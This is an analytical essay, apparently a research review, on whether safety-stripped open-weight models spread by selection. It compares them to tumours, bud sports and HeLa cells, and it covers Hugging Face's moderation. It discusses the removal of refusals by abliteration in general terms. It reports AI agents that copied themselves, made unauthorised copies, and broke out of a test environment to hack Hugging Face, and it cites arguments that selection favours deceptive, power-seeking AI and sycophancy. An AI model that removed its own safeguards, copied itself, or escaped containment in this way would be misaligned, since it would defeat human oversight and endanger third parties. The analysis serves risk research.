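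Stripped models can't copy themselves, but that doesn't rule out their evolving by natural selection. Viruses can't copy themselves either, and they evolve by natural selection, often to the harm of the cells that copy them. Whether a process counts as natural selection depends on how some variants come to leave more copies than others. A cell doesn't choose between two viruses, so the one that exploits it better leaves more copies.

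The navel orange is a different kind of scaffolded reproducer. Its fruit has no seeds, so growers propagate the tree by grafting, and they choose trees whose fruit they can sell. Stripped models resemble the navel orange as long as people choose them for what they do. They would be more like a virus if some trait got them copied whether or not it benefited the people copying them.

### The argument that selection favours selfishness

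The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will push AI in the virus's direction. Boudry and Friederich set out his argument, from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), roughly as follows:

1. Many AI systems exist, they differ in how well they compete, and people copy features of the successful ones. AI systems therefore meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, because organisms that protect themselves and acquire resources leave more offspring. Cooperation evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between individuals who can return favours. These are unlikely to apply between humans and much more capable AI systems.
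3. Companies and governments will adopt whichever AI systems help them beat their rivals, and will hand over more and more decisions to them. The most effective systems will tend to deceive people and seek power.

Hendrycks knows that people do much of the selecting. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology.

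Boudry and Friederich think the argument fails here because Lewontin's conditions cover both kinds of selection, while the second step holds only for blind selection, in which nobody decides what to favour. Dogs meet all three conditions, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them breed. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and their test for it is whether people control reproduction. They see no reason to expect domesticated AI to become selfish, even in a ruthless market.

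They also say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because the result depends on what the breeder wants. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could choose the AI systems that are best at killing.

Stripped models fit this account better than they fit Hendrycks's. Adopters select them for obedience to the user, which isn't selfishness but doesn't make them safe for anyone else. A stripped model is more like a dog that will attack anyone on its owner's command than like a wolf.

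*Uncensored AI in the Wild* and the other tests of stripped models found no sign of selfishness, but they weren't designed to detect it. They measured whether the models answered harmful requests, not whether the models deceived their users or tried to avoid being shut down.

Boudry and Friederich are less convincing when they use other industries to show that competition can make technology safer. Their main examples are aviation and nuclear power, both of which became much safer over several decades. They attribute this to customers' preferences, regulation and liability. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate.

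Airline passengers could die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. When someone uses a stripped model to write phishing messages, the harm falls on the recipients instead of the user. Lacking safeguards gives a model an advantage in competing for such users. Aviation's record is therefore weak evidence of how competition will affect stripped models.

### Many breeders or an ecology

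The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that domestication is the wrong comparison for open-weight models. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone imposing it. One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites, although no one had selected for that.

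In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and replies to objections by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry to the comparison with domestication. The most relevant is that domestication assumes someone is in overall control. With open weights, models are easy to copy and modify, and many people shape which variants succeed, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that selection happens at several stages, so even if a developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement and an attacker for offensive ability.

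Boudry answers that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the often unconscious decisions of thousands of people, with no central programme. He also argues that breeders' varied aims make AI systems less likely to all evolve in one direction, since people have bred dogs in many directions. If some breeders have bad aims, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

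Both descriptions are accurate for stripped models. The many producers and redistributors don't seem to coordinate, as Müller and colleagues describe. But most of them choose models for their own reasons, so Boudry can call them breeders. A few accounts also do much of the copying, so it is less dispersed than one might expect from the number of redistributors.

The two sides reach different conclusions partly because they worry about different things. Müller and colleagues worry about whether anyone could stop the process. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicised their paper, they recommend keeping AI reproduction under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Open-weight models already fail that standard, since no one can recall a file from a private computer. Boudry is concerned with which traits will evolve. Even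 if no one could stop a thousand uncoordinated breeders, they could still produce only obedient animals.

Boudry's point about variety doesn't hold for refusals. Adopters of stripped models include novelists, security testers and criminals, who have different aims but all have a reason to prefer a model that complies. His argument works better for other traits, because a novelist and a security tester want different abilities from a model.

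His point about intentions also needs a qualification. If a novelist's download makes a stripped model more popular and leads someone to copy it, a fraudster may find it more easily. The fraudster intends harm, but the novelist helped spread the model without intending any. Boudry and Friederich do allow for this, saying that market competition can have results that no participant intended.

The debate continued in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged by what they can observe, and bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

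This is true but not entirely reassuring. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Adopters of stripped models often know even less than a potato breeder did, since many choose a model based only on its name and description.

### Whether model lineages are units of selection

The comparison with breeding also requires something that lasts long enough to be bred. Boudry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures". This describes work inside a company reasonably well, since developers there keep the methods that work and discard the rest. It is less accurate for open-weight models, which people copy whole.

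Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats whole lineages of models as things that selection could act on. The paper is mainly about training. It divides a model's average error in predicting text into an unavoidable part and an excess:

best achievable error = unavoidable error + excess error

The excess arises when a model treats different situations as the same even though the text it learns from distinguishes them. For example, a model that can't tell Italian from Spanish will often predict the wrong next word. The excess is zero if the model confuses only situations that make no difference to the text.

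Dalla Riva then argues that competition between models would favour lineages with less excess error. This conclusion depends on stated assumptions about heredity, variation and selection. The experiments use very small models, and the paper is not meant to describe leading AI systems. It therefore shows what would follow if lineages were units of selection, but does not establish that they are.

Stripped models inherit traits reliably within the family of a single base model, but each lineage ends there because producers have to strip every new base model separately. The practice of stripping does carry over from one base model to the next, because people learn the methods, the software and the expectation that someone will do it from one another. Over several years, this practice may be a better candidate for the thing that evolves than any family of model files.

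Selection could still act between model families. If one base model's refusals are harder to remove, it will probably have fewer stripped derivatives, as may have happened with Microsoft's Phi models. But this wouldn't make Phi models rarer, because Microsoft doesn't decide whether to release more of them based on how many stripped derivatives they have.

### Traits that win adopters against their interests

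One can describe any popular variant as manipulating the people who choose it. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet to contain more sugar. Boudry thinks this kind of description is redundant, because people's preferences explain the result. If people breed poodles because they like fluffy dogs, there is no need to attribute a strategy to the poodle's genes.

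A stricter test would be whether a trait makes people copy a model for reasons they would reject if they understood them. The trait would have to offer something immediately attractive with a drawback that is delayed or hard to see, and it would have to be passed on to copies. Boudry's example of cigarettes meets the first requirement, though a company designed them that way.

Flattery is the most obvious candidate. Boudry says pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has already made AI models sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users and praise them. A user might prefer such a model and get worse advice from it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by El and Zou (2025) in which models retrained to win an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully. No published study seems to have tested whether stripped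 models that flatter more attract more adopters.

If this kind of selection happens, it is more likely in paid services than among downloaded files. A company that sells erotic role-play by subscription earns more when customers stay, so it has a reason to offer models that hold their attention, even if some customers would be better off spending less time there. A person who talks to a downloaded model at home for months adds nothing to its download count, and redistributors often copy models without trying them. A trait that takes weeks to take effect would therefore have little influence on how often people copy the file.

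Adopters can also make a model worse without being deceived by any of its traits. Pilgrim and colleagues showed this in a simulated market. Each population had 20 agents that ran the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, but paid one unit for each token of text it produced.

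When an agent ran out of money, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents received no feedback and had no information about the payments, so they couldn't plan to cut costs.

At the start, the average answer took 309 tokens, which left an agent with a net loss of 209 units. At that rate, it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, and an agent could last until the 17th round. But accuracy had also fallen, from 37% to 10%, although the rules neither penalised nor favoured wrong answers. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so prompts that shortened answers also made them less accurate.

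Pilgrim and colleagues ran two comparisons to check that selection was responsible. When they fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%. When they removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise could be chance, but accuracy clearly did not collapse. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

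This experiment involved no adopters, and only prompts evolved, not weights. It doesn't contradict Boudry and Friederich's main claim, because the agents became inaccurate rather than selfish. But it shows that people who set the selection criteria can get something they didn't want if a trait they ignore is tied to one they reward.

Something similar may be happening with abliteration. The abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B did worse than the original on TruthfulQA. If adopters select for compliance and abliteration generally lowers truthfulness, a defect that nobody wanted will become common along with the stripped models. One pair of models is too little evidence to establish a general effect, and producers who notice the defect can try to remove it.

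The "uncensored" models that contained malware are a clearer case of harm to adopters. However, people chose them for the label, not for the malware, which the publisher added deliberately. Boudry attributes this kind of harm to human intentions, and it resembles a seller poisoning food more than a plant evolving to be poisonous.

### Software agents as choosers and copiers

All sides agree that the situation would change if AI systems began to reproduce without people deciding which ones to copy. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. They think AI systems that competed in this way for many generations would probably become selfish. Boudry supports banning the release of systems that copy themselves.

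Software already does much of the stripping and converting of models. Automation alone doesn't make stripped models feral, because people set up the programs, decide what they look for and can turn them off. But it does mean that many copies are made without anyone looking closely at the model first. For example, a redistributor might decide to copy everything with "uncensored" in its name, without choosing each model individually.

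A developer might ask a software agent to build an application and let it find a suitable model, or a company might let an agent decide which models to convert and publish. An agent told to avoid refusals would still be selecting on a person's behalf. If it picked models for reasons no one had specified or checked, people would have less control over which variants spread, even though a person had started the process. No published study seems to have measured how often agents choose models for people, or whether they favour stripped ones.

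There is more evidence that AI systems can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which models did so without explicit instruction, and another in which they exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Open weights could make copying easier, since an agent doesn't have to steal a model that anyone can download.

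An agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The incident is better evidence that agents can act without supervision than that models have started to evolve. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* described the agents' behaviour as a replication strategy, but agents can move between servers during an attack without leaving any lasting descendants, and the comment gives no example of one version of a model outcompeting another.

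Self-copying would lead to evolution only if the copies also varied and passed on their differences. Boudry and Friederich make this point about computer viruses, most of which spread without changing. An agent that could retrain or edit its copies would supply the variation. Lacking refusals might then help a model reproduce directly, since a model that doesn't refuse anything presumably won't refuse to copy itself, whereas at present it helps only to the extent that people want such models.

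There is no agreed way to tell when breeding becomes natural selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but say that regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. For stripped models, one possible measure is the share of new copies that exist because a person chose that particular model. Nobody seems to have estimated this share, but keyword searches and automatic conversion could already put it well below 100%.

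## Where the comparison with cancer holds and where it fails

The comparison holds in that a safety-stripped model and a tumour cell have each lost a restraint that their ancestor had, and their copies inherit the loss. But how far each spreads depends on other features, and the two differ in most of these.

| Feature | Tumour | Stripped models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the copying | The cell itself | People, and programs that people set up | Fails |
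| Where variants come from | Undirected mutations | Deliberate edits with unintended side effects | Weakens |
| What variants compete for | Space and nutrients | Adopters | Weakens |
| What happens to the original | A fitter clone displaces it | It stays in use | Fails for fitter clones |
| Whether lineages mix | Hardly ever | Occasionally, through merges | Mostly holds |
| What the host is | The body that the tumour arose in | Platforms and computers whose owners accept the model | Fails |
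| What ends a lineage | The death of its cells or of the patient | People stop copying and using it | Fails |

The first difference causes several of the others. A mutation spreads in a tumour if it makes cells divide more often or die less often, whether or not this benefits anyone. A lack of refusals doesn't directly cause a model's file to be copied. The file spreads only if people copy it, either because they want a model that doesn't refuse or for some other reason.

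Variants also arise differently from cancer cells, because producers remove refusals on purpose. The side effects of stripping are more like mutations. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, used 21,600 decisions under uncertainty to test models from several families, and found that abliteration changes more than refusals. Adopters who want a model that doesn't refuse also get these other changes, much as a driver mutation brings passenger mutations with it. But a passenger is a separate mutation that happens to be in the same cell. Abliteration is closer to what geneticists call pleiotropy, because a single edit causes both the wanted change and the unwanted ones.

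Harmful passenger mutations can accumulate in a tumour. Its cells don't exchange genes, so a lineage can't easily keep a useful mutation and lose a harmful one that came with it. Sud and Houlston (2026), in *Moving beyond the neutral-Darwinian dichotomy to inform precision oncology*, describe how this makes selection less efficient. Producers of stripped models can avoid a similar buildup of harmful changes by returning to the intact base model and stripping it again with a better method.

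Merging could in principle also help, but merges make up less than 5% of the repositories in 10a Labs' survey. Some of the compressed copies may be of merges, so the share with more than one parent is probably a little higher, but most stripped models seem to have a single line of descent, as tumour cells do.

Models compete less than cells do. An adopter can keep a stripped model and its original on the same disk, and a new file on Hugging Face doesn't replace an old one. Models do compete for adopters' limited attention, but adopters want different things. For example, the 73 copies of the stripped model that a company commissioned come in four formats, including one for Apple computers. A copy that runs well on one kind of machine may have no rival on that kind of machine.

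It is hard to say what corresponds to the patient's body. A tumour feeds on the body it harms, and if it kills the patient, it normally dies too. When someone uses a stripped model for fraud, the victims are usually not the people who store or copy it, so the harm doesn't reduce the number of copies. The comparison is even weaker if society as a whole is the host, because a body's cells all depend on that body to survive, whereas a fraudster can do well at the victims' expense.

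A lineage of models also has no natural death, because anyone who still has a stripped model's file can publish it again, even after years without downloads. 10a Labs says that copies made by the redistributor who is no longer on Hugging Face still exist elsewhere, though it doesn't say how many.

### Neutral growth in tumours

Selection may not explain all the spread within a tumour, so the contrast between cells that outgrow their neighbours and files that people choose is also too simple. Once a tumour has the mutations that let it grow, its cells may all multiply at about the same rate. In this pattern, which biologists call neutral evolution, cells with later mutations become more numerous only because the whole tumour is growing.

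It leaves a recognisable pattern. Suppose that no cells die and that each division adds u new mutations. A mutation that arises when the tumour reaches n cells is in 1/n of them, and it stays in that fraction because every lineage grows equally fast. The mutations found in at least a fraction f of the cells are therefore the ones that arose before the tumour had more than 1/f cells. Reaching that size from one cell takes 1/f − 1 divisions, so the number of such mutations is

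M(f) = u · (1/f − 1)

With ten new mutations per division, 90 mutations would be in at least 10% of the cells and 990 in at least 1%. Plotting M(f), the number of mutations in at least a fraction f of the cells, against 1/f gives a straight line.

In 2016, Williams and colleagues looked for this line in 904 tumours of 14 types. *Signatures of neutral evolution in exponentially growing tumors* reports that 323 of them (36%) fitted it very closely. Williams and colleagues concluded that these tumours had acquired their important mutations early and had evolved neutrally since then.

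Critics replied that a tumour can fit the line without being neutral. Tarabichi, Martincorena and colleagues (2018), in *Neutral tumor evolution?*, simulated 1,919 tumours that contained a fitter subclone (a clone within the tumour) and 1,919 that did not. The test wrongly classified 53.5% of the first group as neutral. Given one tumour from each group, it would have identified the one with selection only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In real tumours that the test had classified as neutral, they found more protein-altering mutations than chance would produce, which is a sign of selection.

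According to *On measuring selection in cancer from subclonal mutation frequencies*, Williams and colleagues answered that the misclassified simulations used extreme values, or involved selection that was strong and early or weak and late. The paper argues that those cases are not unusual, because for almost any strength of selection, a fitter subclone spends most of its time either too rare to detect or already in nearly every cell. Researchers therefore have only a short period to see it spreading.

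Sud and Houlston conclude that tumours lie on a continuum and can move along it. A tumour may evolve almost neutrally until treatment begins, when a resistant subclone may take over. The criticisms show that the 36% figure is unreliable, without establishing that neutral growth is rare.

Neutral evolution concerns competition inside a tumour. It doesn't explain how the tumour began, because even a neutral tumour had to outgrow the normal cells around it. The comparison with stripped models is still useful because a subclone in a neutral tumour can grow from a thousand cells to a million while its share of the tumour stays the same. Stripped models have also become far more numerous, but they may only have kept pace with the growth of Hugging Face.

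The resemblance is limited because a neutral subclone grows only by cell division, while the number of stripped models also grows as producers add new ones. If the share of stripped models stayed the same despite these additions, people might even be copying them less readily than ordinary models.

Tarabichi and colleagues' criticism also applies to download counts. They point out that researchers in ecology and cultural evolution who tried similar tests couldn't rule out selection either, because the distribution of common and rare variants doesn't contain enough information. The concentration of downloads in a few accounts therefore can't show whether adopters prefer those accounts' models or are copying one another.

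### A limited demand and an unlimited advantage

An invented example shows how adopters' preferences can limit a stripped model's spread. Suppose that 10% of adopters want a model without refusals and the other 90% prefer the intact model. The stripped model starts with 1% of adopters. Adopters reconsider their choice at a rate of 0.1 per week, and whenever they do, they take the kind of model they prefer. The stripped model's share after t weeks is then

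x(t) = 0.10 − 0.09 · e^(−0.1t)

For comparison, a clone also starts at 1%. Its advantage over surrounding cells is a constant 0.1 per week, so its share follows the S-shaped curve of the clone-growth formula.

| Week | Clone's share | Stripped model's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 24 | 10% | 9.2% |
| 46 | 50% | 9.9% |
| 68 | 90% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 10.0% |

After 24 weeks, the clone's and the stripped model's shares are almost equal, and no one could tell from those figures alone which population would be taken over. The clone then keeps growing because each cell it replaces leaves room for one of its own, while the stripped model stops spreading because everyone who wants it already has it.

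Improving the stripped model makes it spread faster but doesn't raise the level at which it stops. If it became so attractive that adopters reconsidered twice as often, it would reach 9.2% in 12 weeks instead of 24 and still level off at 10%. Doubling the clone's advantage would bring the clone to half the population in 23 weeks instead of 46, and it would keep spreading after that.

The ceiling depends on why the 90% prefer the intact model. Some may avoid stripped models only because they work less well. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, says that abliterating the most capable models has uncertain results and in many cases can make them perform worse. If producers could prevent this loss of performance, some of the 90% might switch.

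Many real adopters may also have no preference. If 10% want no refusals, 60% want the intact model and 30% take whichever is easier to install, the stripped model could end up with 10% to 40% of adopters, depending on which model a registry such as Ollama offers first.

A ceiling on stripped models' share of adopters is also different from a ceiling on their share of downloads. If 10% of adopters want stripped models and download three each, while everyone else downloads one other model, stripped models would make up 25% of downloads. This could happen if people who dislike refusals are hobbyists who enjoy comparing models.

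A cancer clone's spread can also level off if the clone can live in only part of the tissue. The drug-resistant colorectal cancer cells that Bacevic and colleagues bred outgrew ordinary cells when the drug was present and lost ground without it. If the drug reached only a tenth of a tumour, resistant cells might take over that tenth and go no further. This is the closest cancer comes to the example. The tissue that the drug reaches corresponds to the adopters whose requests an intact model would refuse. Everyone else gains little from the missing refusals and still gets the side effects of stripping.

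Within the 10%, stripped models do compete for the same adopters, so a better one could replace the rest. Something similar may have happened with stripping methods. NPR reported in May 2026 that the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face had grown about tenfold since 2024, and they now outnumber models stripped in other ways. But producers may have switched to abliteration because it was easier, not because adopters preferred the results.

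### What each picture predicts

If stripped models spread like a fitter clone, intact models should lose share until few people use them, but if stripped models spread to meet a limited demand, intact models should remain common. Intact models have remained common so far. By a rough estimate from the download counts in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, stripped models make up no more than about 5% of downloads of text-generating models.

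This evidence rules out a completed takeover, but not one in its early stages. In the numerical example, the clone takes more than 16 weeks to reach 5%, and a slower clone could take decades. A better reason to doubt that stripped models will displace intact ones is that developers keep releasing intact models for their own purposes, and producers need those releases as starting material.

The two pictures also imply different outcomes when a developer releases a new base model. An existing cancer clone can spread to another organ, but existing stripped models can't convert a new base model, so a new wave of stripping should follow each major release. The number of repositories did increase after major releases in 2023, and many producers later turned to Qwen as it became widely used.

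Tumours also have waves. Sud and Houlston give the example of *EGFR* T790M, a lung cancer mutation that is often undetectable before treatment but spreads rapidly once patients receive a drug it resists. The resistant cells descend from the existing tumour, whereas producers start each wave of stripped models from an intact model.

Older stripped models remain on Hugging Face after newer ones appear. Of the repositories 10a Labs found that derive from Western base models, 52% descend from Llama, 17% from Google's Gemma and 15% from Mistral's models. These counts include everything posted since January 2024, so they show that the families coexist on the platform but not that people still use the older ones.

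The surge in late 2025 followed the release of a program that automated stripping, so it resembles a rise in the mutation rate more than a change in either the advantage of existing variants or what adopters wanted.

Finally, if demand drives the copying, copies should increase when people ask for them. A cancer clone's growth doesn't depend on requests. The largest redistributor takes requests, and one company paid a producer to make a stripped model, so some copying responds to demand. 10a Labs says that in the cases it observed, redistributors followed demand more than they followed producers' release schedules, but it doesn't report how many of the roughly 3,000 discussions on the largest redistributor's request page concerned stripped models, or how many requests led to a copy.

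A stronger test would compare two similar models, one of which refuses fewer harmless requests. If people want stripped models mainly to avoid such refusals, that model should have fewer stripped derivatives and fewer downloads of them. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

### Variants that people spread

Some biological variants also became common because people copied them, and these variants might offer a better comparison than cancer does.

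#### Bud sports

A bud sport is a shoot, flower or fruit that looks different from the rest of the plant. Foster and Aranzana (2018), in *Attention sports fans!*, explain that the cause is often a mutation in a single cell of the plant's growing tip. That cell's descendants form part or all of the tip, and the shoot that grows from it has the new trait. This is a somatic mutation, like those in a tumour. A grower who likes the result can cut the shoot and graft it onto another tree, and trees propagated this way usually have the trait too.

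People have found and copied many sports. Growers knew of at least 1,664 in fruit trees by 1936, and more than 170 commercial varieties of peach and nectarine began as sports. The popular trait often results from the loss of a gene or its function. White grapes result from mutations that disable genes for red pigment, and one Japanese pear lost a gene that had made its flowers reject their own pollen.

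Bud sports resemble stripped models in several ways that cancer does not. People do the copying, and the original usually survives because some people still want it. For example, Pinot blanc is a white sport in the Pinot noir lineage, and growers still plant both because some drinkers want red wine and others white. The same change can also arise independently many times. Nectarines probably arose from peaches more than once, and growers often see new nectarine sports in their orchards. Some sports can pass their mutation on through seeds, which lets breeders combine it with traits from other plants, somewhat as merging combines traits from different models.

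Growers can also select by label. *Multi-omics analyses reveal MdMYB10 hypermethylation being responsible for a bud sport* describes the Oregon Spur II apple, the fifth generation of sports that growers selected from Red Delicious for redder fruit. Some of these trees in China have reverted to green fruit. Orchard households mostly take cuttings without checking the parent tree, so they have spread the green form by mistake and lost money. A redistributor who chooses models by the word "uncensored" could similarly spread a mislabeled model.

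Bud sports are the best fit among these cases, but they differ from stripped models in three ways. Growers wait for a sport to appear, while producers of stripped models make the change they want. Grafted trees take up land, so growers who plant more of one sport may have to plant less of something else. And a grower who chooses a white grape doesn't put anyone else at risk, whereas an adopter who chooses a stripped model may intend to use it against other people.

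#### The sweet almond

The sweet almond is closer to a stripped model in what it lost, a chemical defence. Wild almonds contain amygdalin, a bitter substance that can poison people who eat enough of them. According to *An Atlas of Genomic Resources for Studying Rosaceae Fruits and Ornamentals*, Sánchez-Pérez and colleagues found in 2019 that a single-letter change in DNA prevents sweet almonds from making it. The mutation disables a protein that switches on two genes needed to make amygdalin. *Detection and distribution of two dominant alleles* later identified a second mutation in the same gene with the same effect, so almonds seem to have lost this defence at least twice. According to *Beautiful and delicious mutants*, people selected the almonds they could eat.

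In both cases, people disliked a defence and copied variants without it. But the almond's mutation is inherited through seeds and is in every cell of the tree, so it isn't an example of somatic evolution. One copy of either mutation is enough to make the kernels sweet, and a tree with a single copy passes it to about half its offspring.

The defences also protect different parties. Amygdalin protects the almond tree's seeds from animals that would eat them, and removing it made almonds safer for people. Refusals are meant to protect people from what a user might do with the model's answers, so a model without them is more dangerous to people other than the user.

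#### HeLa cells

HeLa cells are cancer cells that people have deliberately kept alive and shared. Doctors took the original sample in February 1951 from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a patient in Baltimore, without her knowledge or consent. Discover's *No Longer Human* reports that the cells doubled in number every day in the laboratory. According to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *HeLa Cell Line*, the researcher who first grew them offered vials to colleagues, and laboratories around the world came to use them.

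At this stage, HeLa cells spread much as stripped models do. Researchers requested them and passed them on because they were useful. But the cells also spread without anyone's consent, by getting into other cultures and outgrowing them. In 1968, the geneticist Stanley Gartler revealed that many supposedly separate cell lines were HeLa cells. According to Discover, one stray HeLa cell could take over a dish within a month, which is plausible because a cell that doubles daily has about a billion descendants after 30 days.

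People can also use a stripped model without knowing it. The erotic role-play service that renamed its models is one example. Someone merging models may also choose a stripped parent for other reasons, and people who use the merge may not know it's there. In each case, though, someone selected or combined the files. A stripped model on a disk doesn't grow into the other models stored there. HeLa cells that contaminate a dish do spread among the other cells, as ordinary cancer does, so they are a closer match for stripped models when laboratories share them.

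#### Transmissible cancer in dogs

Canine transmissible venereal tumour spreads without help from people. Living cancer cells pass from one dog to another, usually during mating, and grow into a tumour in the new host. All of these tumours descend from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Dogs don't mate in order to pass on the tumour, and the cells that spread are those that can establish themselves in another dog.

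Of the biological cases, the dog tumour is the worst match for how stripped models spread now. A stripped model would resemble the tumour if it could install itself on new computers through ordinary contact between machines, and if versions that did this better became more common.

### The reply that selection is selection

Someone could accept all these differences and still argue that they don't matter, because selection by people is still selection. The biologist Leigh Van Valen took this position about HeLa cells. He and Virginia Maiorana proposed in 1991 that the cells had become a new species, which they named *Helacyton gartleri*. According to Discover, other biologists objected that the cells survive only in artificial conditions, so their evolution has little relevance to evolution in nature. Van Valen replied that organisms adapt to parks and cities, which people also created, and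 that modern corn can't survive without human help either. The marine biologist Richard Strathmann, who had reached a similar conclusion about HeLa cells, added that biomedical researchers are part of nature.

The reply is right about definitions. Lewontin's conditions can be met whatever causes one variant to leave more copies than another, and the Price equation applies equally well to cells, grapevines and model files. Van Valen was also right that a human environment doesn't turn natural selection into breeding. Researchers supply cultured cells with a dish and nutrients, but the fastest-growing cells take over whether or not anyone wants them to. Similarly, a doctor's choice of cancer drug gives resistant cells an advantage, even though the doctor wants to get rid of them.

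But a definition isn't enough to predict how far a variant will spread. Nor is knowing that a stripped model gained share last year enough to predict whether it will next year. Predicting the spread of a resistant clone requires knowing how quickly its cells divide and die, how much room they have and whether the treatment will continue. For a stripped model, it requires knowing how many people want a model without refusals, how many already have one, and which models the registries and redistributors offer. If a registry changed its default model, a stripped model's rate of spread might rise or fall sharply without any change to its weights.

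## What has been tried to slow the spread

People copy stripped models, so the spread depends on what those people can and want to do. Developers can make refusals harder to remove, or reduce demand by training models to refuse fewer harmless requests. Hosts can take down models and accounts, or make them harder to find. Companies have tried most of these measures only in part, and no published study seems to have measured whether any of them reduced the number of people using stripped models.

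### Making refusals harder to remove

Stripping is effective because a model that loses its refusals keeps its knowledge. Developers can limit that knowledge by filtering dangerous material, such as documents about biological weapons, out of the training data. Someone can still remove the model's refusals later, but its answers will contain little useful information about the filtered subjects.

WXXI News reports that, in early research, filtering training data reduced how often models gave harmful information about such weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-weight models on filtered data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on text about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

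Attempts to protect a finished model against retraining have been less successful. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) found such defences vulnerable to simple attacks. No developer of open-weight models seems to have publicly demonstrated refusals that outsiders can't remove.

Filtering suits narrow technical subjects. It would not affect erotic role-play, and it would do little about phishing, because a model that can write a persuasive business email can also write a fraudulent one. It also makes models less useful to legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher may need some of the same biology as someone making a weapon. Filtering protects only new models, and people can keep using and copying those already released.

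### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party copy with commentary, Hugging Face's banned content includes content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Another clause lets the company moderate machine-learning content outside the listed categories. ConductAtlas notes that this clause gives no criteria or process for doing so.

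It is unclear how these rules apply to a general-purpose model that will write malware if asked but also does harmless work, such as writing a novel. Hugging Face could treat any such model as content that generates malicious code, or it could act only when the publisher advertises the model for writing malware.

In the best-documented case, Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained. According to 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language summary of the investigation, the removed model was a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had described as being for offensive cyber operations. Hugging Face took it down in early October, but the same publisher's other "unrestricted" and "abliterated" models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5%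 of harmful requests. A different account was offering a GLM-5.3 derivative that it said had passed tests of writing ransomware and keyloggers, programs that record what someone types.

The second publisher's claim appears to fall under the clause on malicious code, so the rules would have allowed Hugging Face to remove more than it did. If the company acts mainly on descriptions, publishers can keep their models online by describing them more carefully.

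Enforcement has been similarly inconsistent for image tools. Some of these are small files that adapt an image generator to produce fake nude pictures of a particular person, which the content policy forbids. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that Hugging Face had removed some of them after earlier press investigations but still hosted many others. Most of the users Transformer had previously identified appeared to have kept their accounts. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a study in which the non-profit AI Forensics audited Spaces, the applications that users run on Hugging Face's site. Only 3% of the audited Spaces checked what they produced.

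Part of the explanation may be that Hugging Face depends on people to report problems. According to its help page *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. People who download a stripped model because it doesn't refuse have little reason to report it for that.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promised that developers would still choose their own models, software and hardware (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*). That promise concerns competition and leaves open what Nvidia will do about stripped models. The October removal came after the announcement, but one removal is not enough to show a change of policy.

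### Whether the 936 copies survived

The second-largest redistributor's account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting data in early March 2026. The account had published 936 compressed copies, or 11% of those in the survey. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the account holder removed it, so the removal may not have been enforcement.

10a Labs says that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", and argues from this case that removing models at their source doesn't meaningfully reduce availability. However, it reports no search for the copies after the account disappeared. Its counts come from data it collected before then, and its argument rests on the survey's average of 2.4 compressed copies per original.

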